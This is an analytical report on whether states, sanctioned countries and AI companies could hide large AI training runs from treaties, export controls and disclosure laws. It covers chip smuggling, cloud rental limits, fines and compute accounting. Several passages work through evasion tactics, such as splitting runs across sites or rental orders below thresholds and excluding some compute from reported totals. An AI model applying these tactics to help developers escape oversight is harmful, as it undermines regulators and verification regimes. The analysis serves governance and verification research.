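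A state could use separate crews and suppliers for each site, but that would take more people and money. It also couldn't separate the sites completely, because they have to exchange data throughout the training run.

### When a state would gain from splitting

A state's reasons for splitting a run depend first on whether a treaty restricts its training. Without one, it would split a run only to avoid the attention of rivals, because domestic law exempts most of its own AI work. If a treaty required states to declare sites with more than 10,000 chips, a state could split the run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each and declare none of them. An inspector who found one site would still have to prove that it was part of a larger run.

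The much stricter draft by Scher and colleagues would remove most of this benefit. It sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so a single unregistered site with 5,000 chips would already be a serious violation. To keep every site within the limit, a state would need 6,250 sites for 100,000 chips, even with no loss of efficiency. Splitting the run this way would be safer than using one large site with a 50 percent risk of discovery only if each small site had less than about a 0.011 percent chance of being found. The draft also forbids small sites to train a model together, although MIRI concedes that the owner of one small site could deny taking part in anything larger. MIRI has since added a limit on chip memory, which it expects to nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee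 that none of them would report the project.

The size of the run matters just as much. In the two years that Rahman allows for a run under a strict treaty, one site with 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. That is above California's threshold and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A state that can wait two years has no reason to split a run of this size, because it could probably hide the one building it needs. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take four such sites for two years or 32 for 90 days, assuming that distribution doesn't reduce efficiency. A hidden run of more than about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need more than the million or so untraced chips, however the state arranged them.

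Splitting therefore makes most sense for a state when the training run takes roughly 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and only if the state doubts it could hide a larger site. The case for splitting gets weaker every year for a model of fixed capability, because better training methods let a single small site do more. Unlike a state, a company or criminal group can't rely on the police and the electricity company to keep its secret, so even a site with 5,000 chips may be too risky. If it has the chips at all, smaller sites may be its only option.

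A 90-day run in one place can finish before slow inspectors arrive, but probably not if they can get in quickly. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers lists international search warrants among more than 20 ways for states to verify limits on AI research. A warrant that worked for datacenters would end a state's control over who enters a building, which is one of its main advantages. The state might then want to split the run across smaller sites that inspectors are less likely to choose, provided that one search didn't reveal the rest.

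Chip supply limits every version of the plan, and splitting the run makes the shortage worse. With a 30 percent penalty, the state needs 130,000 untracked chips instead of 100,000. Rahman therefore considers a chip registry especially effective against distributed training.

Inspectors would also have to check how states use the chips they declare. A state with a million chips would need only 3,200 of them, or 0.3 percent, for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which datacenters record what their chips do and show that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run.

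### Datacenters that states link openly

States also have ordinary reasons to connect datacenters. China's Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation, is a research network that covers 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometers of optical links. According to *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (China Daily, 2025, republished by the Chinese Academy of Engineering), it is an open testbed for research institutions and companies. In one demonstration, it carried 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope to a university in another province in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. The 1.6-hour transfer ran at about 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of the speed of a standard datacenter link. The comparison is generous, though, because 699 days implies less than 10 megabits per second,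 which is slower than many home connections.

The network can also reserve capacity, which matters for training because a delay on one link can hold up every site. *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (Jin, 2025) describes a test with interfering traffic in which a reserved channel kept its speed of 50 gigabits per second, while an ordinary one fell from 42 to less than 1. Liu Yunjie, who heads the project, says that training a model with about 100 billion parameters across sites takes more than 500,000 rounds of about 16 seconds each, or roughly three months. Without reserved capacity, interfering traffic would add more than 20 seconds to each round.

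Liu also claims that chips pooled over 2,000 kilometers are 98 percent as efficient as a single datacenter. If this were true of large training runs, 30 percent would be far too high an estimate of the penalty for a state with such a network. But Jin gives no details of the test behind the figure, and Zhou and colleagues complain that Chinese organizations announce training runs across distant sites but disclose little about them. They mention a run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two telecom companies that combined different types of chips over 1,500 kilometers.

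The official reason for pooling chips is that China's advanced computing capacity is "few, mixed and scattered". Zhou and colleagues explain that export controls have made Nvidia chips scarce, Chinese manufacturers use several incompatible designs, and local governments' building projects have spread chips across many cities. They mainly have in mind customers that want to adapt an existing model with a few dozen chips, far fewer than the 100,000 a secret run would use.

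Treaty inspectors therefore couldn't treat a fast link between two datacenters as a sign of cheating. They would have to find out which chips were at each end and what those chips were computing. A state could also develop and test distributed training methods in public without breaking any rule.

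## Could sanctioned states assemble enough chips and rented cloud?

A state can hide a large training run only if it has the chips, and the United States tries to keep advanced chips away from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It has only partly succeeded with China, which holds several hundred times as many H100-equivalents as a 90-day run at the EU's threshold needs. Russia probably has enough for one such run. Nothing public suggests that Iran or North Korea has enough, although North Korea has stolen far more money than the chips would cost.

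### China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organizations own or rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, roughly an eighth of the world's total. That figure is the median, and the 90 percent interval is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
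| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A companion article estimated nearly the same total from the compute China needs to train and run its models. ChinaTalk still claims only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it would be almost 90 times the 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP.

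These chips are not all equally good for training. The count compares peak speeds, and ChinaTalk notes that nobody outside China has established whether Chinese chips reach the speeds their makers promise. Nearly half of the legally imported capacity is H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that are better for running models than for training them.

China's legal chip imports may grow. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, began deciding case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, instead of presuming refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed.

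### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. One starts from the supply side, with allegations in indictments and press reports that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that investigators and journalists detect 25 percent of smuggling, but they allow for anything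 from 10 to 80 percent. For every 100,000 chips in known cases, the total would be 400,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, a million at 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent. This explains much of the width of the interval. The median from this method is 530,000.

The other method estimates sales in the grey market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines both methods, with more weight on the supply side because indictments contain specific quantities.

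Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's, partly because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which are much faster. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 covers the period through 2025.

The three estimates overlap, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its grey-market method on CNAS's. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced charges in the Supermicro case.

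### Prosecutions and investigations

In the largest case so far, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Another, the company's co-founder, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third is a fugitive, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

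A Southeast Asian company paid the $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, but they may not all have gone to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth did, within a few weeks in 2025. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the total arrived.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the second-largest case, but no court has tested the suspicions. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The US government began investigating in 2024 and had disclosed no charges by November 2026, when Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* described the case. Later that month the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist,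 and Singapore's prime minister said his country's investigation would continue (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026)). Singapore's police had so far found no offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted, in H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
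|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | One guilty plea, two defendants' cases pending |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Under investigation, no US charges disclosed |
| Fraud case in Singapore against Li Ming and others | 5,600 | Pending |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |

Most of the alleged volume depends on a few large cases, with Supermicro and Megaspeed making up about 90 percent of the total. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the total falls to about 171,000. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

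The chips from a much smaller case would be enough for a large training run. The Hao Global case involved 1,776 chips, which probably reached China, according to the plea deal. Those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about five and a half months.

ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, but this handicap is probably not decisive. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.1-405B, a 90-day run on 3,200 chips would have about 140 unexpected interruptions, some of them caused by software. Even if every interruption destroyed a chip, the operator would need spares for only about 4 percent of its chips. A lack of engineers who can diagnose the faults might delay the run more than the lack of repairs.

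### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing capacity abroad. For years this was generally lawful. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent a million H100-equivalents, mostly at sites in Southeast Asia that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

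The same company can be involved in both legal rental and smuggling. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Megaspeed lawfully rented capacity in Malaysia to Alibaba, and that some of Megaspeed's servers later went to a Shanghai company in violation of US controls.

Distance hardly matters to a training run inside one rented datacenter. The chips exchange gradients with each other, and the customer only has to send the training text and collect the finished model. A reader made the point about distance in a comment on a ChinaTalk article, which doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on chips abroad, because signals take too long to travel. Delay becomes a problem if a customer links datacenters in different countries, and low-communication training was developed for that situation.

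The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much compute a foreign datacenter can provide to companies from restricted countries without a license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. All such customers of a datacenter share the limit, so one Chinese customer may use up another's allowance. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 restricted countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

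The rule's main burden is identifying customers. A chip supplier must obtain the results of the datacenter's customer checks, which must show whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the checks may have to look beyond the customer, because a customer from a permitted country might be training a model for a company from a restricted one. Datacenters that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Datacenters that provide computing only for product or content recommendations are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

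BIS also says that part of this trade was already illegal. A 2023 rule bans exports of advanced chips to third countries "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now interprets the ban to cover exports to a datacenter where such a company uses more than half of the compute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

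A Chinese company that is not on a sanctions list can still lawfully rent from a foreign datacenter without a license if it and other restricted customers stay below both limits. The rule also doesn't cover datacenters in the United States, because chips used there aren't exported. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but according to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department has not yet implemented the proposal. So a datacenter in Malaysia may have to examine its Chinese customers more closely than one in Virginia does.

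The rule may not survive a court challenge in full. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to rented computing, which suggests BIS thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate had not by late November, and unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. The weaker Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026)).

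For China, renting is mainly a way around export controls. It is less suitable for a run the state wants to keep secret, because the work happens on foreign territory and the provider has records of the customer, the payments and the number of chips.

### Russia

There is no count of Russia's chips like the ones for China, and the public evidence is old. The four fastest Russian machines on the TOP500 list, a public ranking of supercomputers, date from 2021. The technology company Yandex built three, and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, built the other. Together they contain about 4,600 A100s, the generation before the H100, equivalent to about 1,400 H100s. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take all four machines nearly seven months, and they could do no other work during that time.

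Russia has probably added to this since then. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing trade records, that an Indian company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers that year, worth about $300 million. This model normally holds eight AI chips, so the shipments may have contained almost 9,000. If the chips were all H100s and ended up with one owner, they could perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in about 11 months. The records don't show who used the servers or whether they were ever in one place.

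Russia also has experienced staff, since both Yandex and Sberbank train their own language models. Together, these resources make a Russian training run at the EU's threshold plausible and one at California's possible but slow. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 9,000 H100s more than four years.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a reported speed of about half a petaflop, which ten or so H100s could match in ordinary scientific computing. Iran may own many more chips than that, through smuggling or private companies, but no public evidence shows a cluster of even a few hundred. The same is true of North Korea.

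A lack of public evidence is weak proof that no such cluster exists. A room with 1,000 chips would look ordinary from outside, and the Hao Global case involved more chips than that. Vendors in China's grey market told reporters about orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one of 2,000. A buyer would need 11 to 16 of the smaller orders to collect 3,200 chips. UN sanctions have banned sales of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea since 2017, but they depend on its neighbors to enforce them.

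North Korea has enough money to buy the chips. The FBI holds it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put its thefts for the whole year at about $2 billion. Buying 3,200 H100s with servers and networking would cost about $220 million at the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times that price, which would raise the total to as much as $440 million, less than a third of the amount stolen from Bybit.

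North Korea can't spend everything it steals, because exchanges freeze some of the funds and middlemen take a share. American and UN officials say that much of the rest goes to nuclear weapons and missiles. An AI program would have to compete with these for money, and it would also need engineers experienced with large clusters. North Korea has skilled hackers, but no public evidence shows that it has trained a large model. It could instead adapt an open-weight model for a small fraction of the cost of training its own.

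Renting would be cheaper, at about $19 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but American sanctions forbid US companies from selling any amount of cloud services to the governments of Iran and North Korea. Cloud providers may have difficulty recognizing these customers. In one American case, North Korean IT workers used false identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. If companies that hired and paid these workers were fooled, a cloud provider that only checks documents and takes payment could plausibly miss a North Korean customer too. An order for thousands of chips should, however, attract more attention than a job application.

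### What distributed training would add

Much of the Chinese grey market deals in small lots of chips, including A100s, H100s and Blackwell chips, and many sellers handle only dozens of chips a month. Distributed training could combine these lots into one large cluster without anyone moving them. But a state that has already brought the chips into the country can usually put them in one building, and China's police aren't looking for them.

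Pooling is more useful when the chips belong to different owners. A Chinese company that has bought 300 smuggled chips for its own business won't readily hand them over, but it might lend them at night or for a few weeks. This would not need a secret program, because China's government already openly encourages organizations to link scattered datacenters. The government could probably also requisition the chips if it badly wanted them in one place.

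Mixing different chips can slow training even in one building, because if all the chips have to finish each step together, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. A developer can avoid much of this delay by grouping similar chips and using low-communication training between the groups. Progress in low-communication training would therefore make smuggled chips more useful even to a state that never splits a run across sites.

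Splitting a training run helps sanctioned states most when they rent chips. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would fit into five rental orders of fewer than 758 H100s each, if the providers had no other restricted customers. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". That term plainly covers one operator with several sites, but it is less clear whether it covers five unrelated companies whose machines are connected only by the customer's software, and who might not know about one another.

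Splitting a large cloud order into smaller ones would help a Chinese company that can lawfully rent a small amount. It would help Iran or North Korea much less, because American providers are barred from serving them at any size. With five orders, they would have to pass five identity checks instead of one.

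## Would a large AI company gain by hiding a training run?

A large AI company can get chips and cloud capacity far more easily than Iran or North Korea can, and it may already train a single model across several datacenters. But it has little reason to do this in secret, because under the disclosure laws of late 2026 a company would usually lose more by hiding a large run than by reporting it. A ban or a licensing system would give companies a stronger reason to cheat, although the best place to hide a run might then be a datacenter that regulators already know about.

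### Training openly at several sites

Google confirmed that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at several sites but would not say how many, according to DCD's *Training Gemini*. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later run that used groups of 8,960 chips in several datacenters. Hardware failed several times an hour, but the software dropped the affected chips and resumed training within tens of seconds. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing.

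In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketched a much larger run at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The chips would process each batch of text for about five seconds, then exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site.

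The sites would need 4,800 kilometers of fiber optic cable with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters. Nobody has built such a network, and a company would need permits from many local authorities.

Splitting the run across sites would also fail to hide it. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the level at which satellite searches become fairly reliable, and crews would have to bury cable along major highways. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power, because each link adds a point of failure and future training methods may need more communication than long-distance links allow.

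### Is a short list of owners enough?

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argued in 2024 that distributed training undermines compute thresholds. For example, the Biden administration had proposed identity checks on cloud customers, which Ball expected to apply only above a certain amount of compute. He pointed out that a customer who knows the limit can split a run into parts small enough to stay under it. Ball did not expect OpenAI or another leading company to do this and was more worried about other actors.

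Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Transformer in 2025 that fears of companies using distributed training to escape oversight were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough datacenters to train a leading model, even across many locations. A government could track their chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who split up their work. According to the article, a secret network of datacenters would also need large fiber projects, which are easy to notice.

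Ownership data support Heim and Pilz. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the other 29 percent amounts to millions of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most compute goes to users other than the leading AI developers, so a government would have to watch many of the owners' customers too.

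Ball was worried mainly about actors outside the dozen, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The companies on the list pose a harder problem. Regulators can tell from chip ownership which companies could train a large model, but they still have to rely on those companies to report what they have trained. Google's chip purchases, for example, don't show whether a particular run passed 10^26 FLOP.

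The case for watching owners may also weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. This requires chips to exchange data less often than ordinary training does, so a company could use smaller sites with slower connections between them. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in the Transformer article that nobody yet understood the method well.

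### Fines and the cost of hiding

The newest disclosure law is Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act. The table lists the maximum fines for large developers.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
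| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The legislature cut New York's fines by 90% when it amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before developing a model above the threshold in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $90,000 for a 90-day run, under the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

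Hiding a run costs much more than this. The next table uses the earlier estimates to show the cost of splitting a run at California's threshold and one the size of Grok 4's, at mid-October rental prices. The last row is the most speculative, because Rahman's threefold estimate was for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

| How the company splits the run | Extra cost at 10^26 FLOP ($190 million run) | Extra cost at 5 × 10^26 FLOP ($950 million run) |
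|---|---|---|
| A few large sites with fast links, 5 percent | $10 million | $48 million |
| 20 medium sites, 30 percent | $57 million | $285 million |
| Many small sites on ordinary internet connections, 200 percent | $380 million | $1.9 billion |

The cheapest option hides nothing, because the sites are large. So the relevant comparison starts at about $57 million.

Suppose a company ignores all three state laws and prosecutors prove ten violations of each. The fines would be at most $10 million in California and $28 million each in New York and Illinois, or $66 million in total. If F is the total fine and p is the chance that someone discovers a hidden run, hiding the run saves (1 − p)F on average compared with breaking the rules openly. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, that is $33 million, which is less than the extra cost of splitting the run.

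A European fine could reverse that result. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3 percent fine would be €600 million, so the same 50 percent chance of escaping discovery would save €300 million on average. But if complying cost €20 million a year in staff and testing (an invented figure), it would be far cheaper than buying extra hardware and facing a 50 percent chance of a €600 million fine. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which might cost more than the fine.

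Raising fines without improving detection could backfire by making hiding more attractive than open defiance. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have tied fines to the cost of the compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's maximum fines as 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a $190 million run, the maximums would be $19 million and $57 million, so one repeat violation could have cost as much as splitting the run 20 ways.

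Complying with the American laws also reveals little. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, a transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The company does not have to publish the amount of compute or the location of the chips. It can redact trade secrets, and its reports to the state on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. A company that only wants to keep its training methods from competitors can do so legally.

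### Who else would know

Besides fines, the company risks exposure by its own staff. Many engineers and managers work on a large training run, and a company can't jail them for talking about it. Suppose again that each person has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the secret in a year. With 1,000 people, the chance of exposure is 22 percent during a 90-day run, but they will still know about the run after it ends, and the chance rises to 95 percent within three years. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report violations to the authorities, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar protections in the new Illinois law.

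Some companies would also have to hide the run from the cloud providers that rent them chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A provider may not know what its customer is training, but it knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Several of these providers have also invested in their customers and have an interest in keeping them out of trouble. Google and Meta own their datacenters, so they have no outside provider that could notice a hidden run.

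From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that Latham & Watkins calls a first. An auditor who checks whether a company has followed its safety procedures could miss a run that the company left out of its documents. A financial auditor might be more likely to find the run if the company had rented the chips, because the company would have to explain a $190 million cloud bill. A run on the company's own chips would produce no separate bill.

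Shareholders could sue under federal securities law if a company misled them about a hidden run, even though the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue. If the hidden model hurt someone, the victim's lawyers could present the secrecy as evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company that sells to banks and governments might also lose customers who no longer trusted its safety reports. These costs could easily exceed a $1 million fine, but nobody has measured how much they deter AI companies.

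### If governments banned or licensed large runs

Current laws let a company train any model as long as it assesses the risks and files the required documents. Under a ban, or if regulators refused it a license, the company would have to give up the model to comply. It would then weigh the cost of hiding the training run against everything it could earn from the model.

Suppose a forbidden model of Grok 4's size would bring in $5 billion. Training it at 20 sites would cost about $1.24 billion, which is $950 million plus 30 percent. If discovery meant only losing the model, the company would profit on average as long as the chance of discovery was below 75 percent. If discovery also brought $10 billion in fines and lost business, the chance would have to be below 25 percent. The $5 billion and $10 billion figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on penalties beyond the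 loss of the model.

The company might have trouble collecting the $5 billion, because selling the model would reveal that it exists. It could instead use the model privately to improve smaller, legal ones. This is an ordinary technique, and Google already trains its smaller Gemini models partly on the outputs of larger ones.

Large companies sometimes cheat when a rule sets a hard limit. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. It sold such cars in the United States for about six years before regulators, following up on road tests by independent researchers, made it admit the deception in 2015. The affair cost it more than €30 billion. Volkswagen's auditors, shareholders and thousands of engineers did not prevent the fraud. The researchers could measure the exhaust of a car that anyone could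 buy, but nobody can run a similar test on a finished model to find out how much compute went into it.

A company that cheated probably wouldn't need secret sites. The next table compares the number of chips needed for a 90-day run in one place with Epoch AI's median estimates of how many chips five developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP | Share needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
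|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2 percent | 9 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3 percent | 13 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 3 percent | 16 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 5 percent | 26 percent |

These totals include the chips that serve customers, and the estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta. Still, a run at California's threshold would use a small share of any of these companies' compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, so managers could describe a forbidden run as a series of experiments. An inspector could not detect the run by counting chips and buildings.

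For this reason, records of what declared chips are computing would do more to stop a large company from hiding a training run than a search for hidden datacenters would. Distribution might help the company a little if the records were weak. The company could split the run across several declared sites so that few local managers saw all of it.

Voluntary promises give a company less reason to hide a training run. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million, so a promise in the framework to stop training under certain conditions has some legal force. But the developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is much easier than training in secret. A company has more reason to secretly break a pause agreed with rivals, because it would gain on those that stopped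 training.

### Arguing about the numbers

A company that wants to avoid today's duties has easier options than hiding a training run, such as counting its compute in a favorable way. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer, but it does not define exactly which operations belong to each stage. New York also counts compute cumulatively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

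Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on text and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and software then adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better ones. If generating the answers took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the company left that out, its total would be 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. A court might well reject this method, since the act covers computing for reinforcement learning in general, but the state would first have to find out how the company had calculated its total.

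The act also doesn't mention the compute behind a larger model that writes training text for a smaller one, or count the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. Ball wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 models, which improved with more time to reason about each question, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047 because they were too small. SB 53 covers the reinforcement learning that produced such models but not the extra reasoning afterwards.

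These arguments matter only near the threshold. For a run the size of Grok 4's, a company would have to leave out 80 percent of the compute to report 10^26 FLOP, which would be hard to pass off as a difference of interpretation.

A large company could also get around the rules by paying a startup that it doesn't control to train a model, then licensing the result. SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates only if one company controls the other or the same owner controls both, so the large company's revenue would not count toward the startup's. If the startup's revenue were below the $500 million limit, the civil penalties would not apply. Doing part of the work abroad might also reduce a company's duties, depending on where it sells the model.

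California may tighten its definitions. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. Often they can't yet, because estimates like Epoch AI's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far too wide for outsiders to tell whether a run used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

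## Could countries with weak AI rules host parts of a training run?

A company could also try to avoid its home country's rules by training in a compute haven, a country with usable AI chips and little oversight of how people use them. Several countries qualify, but developers currently gain little by training there, because the EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, and American companies own most of the chips. Havens would be much more useful if some governments banned large training runs and others refused to.

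### Countries with enough chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first attempt to map rentable AI chips by country. They checked where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered such chips in October 2023 and found them in only 30 countries. Of these, 17 had chips suited to training large models, while 13 had only an older type better suited to running finished ones. The United Arab Emirates had neither, and Saudi Arabia and Malaysia had only the older type. The survey counted locations, not chips, and left out private clusters.

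The group found 32 countries with specialized AI datacenters in its 2025 count, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which also uses Oxford data, gives 33, of which 24 have chips suitable for training.

The Gulf and Southeast Asia are building data centers quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that Southeast Asia already hosts most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. Developers may never finish some of these, but a 90-day training run at California's compute threshold needs only about 40 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the UAE's announced capacity.

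Most countries with weak AI rules have no prospect of hosting part of a training run. In June 2025, high-income countries had 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers, according to the World Bank's *Compute*.

Lax AI rules would not attract many datacenters by themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American datacenter more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that getting electricity quickly matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. The United States and the UAE rank highest in its comparison of countries. Avoiding the paperwork that current AI laws require would save a company little compared with the cost of a delay. A country is therefore more likely to become a haven by accident, because it connects datacenters quickly and hasn't yet written rules for large training runs.

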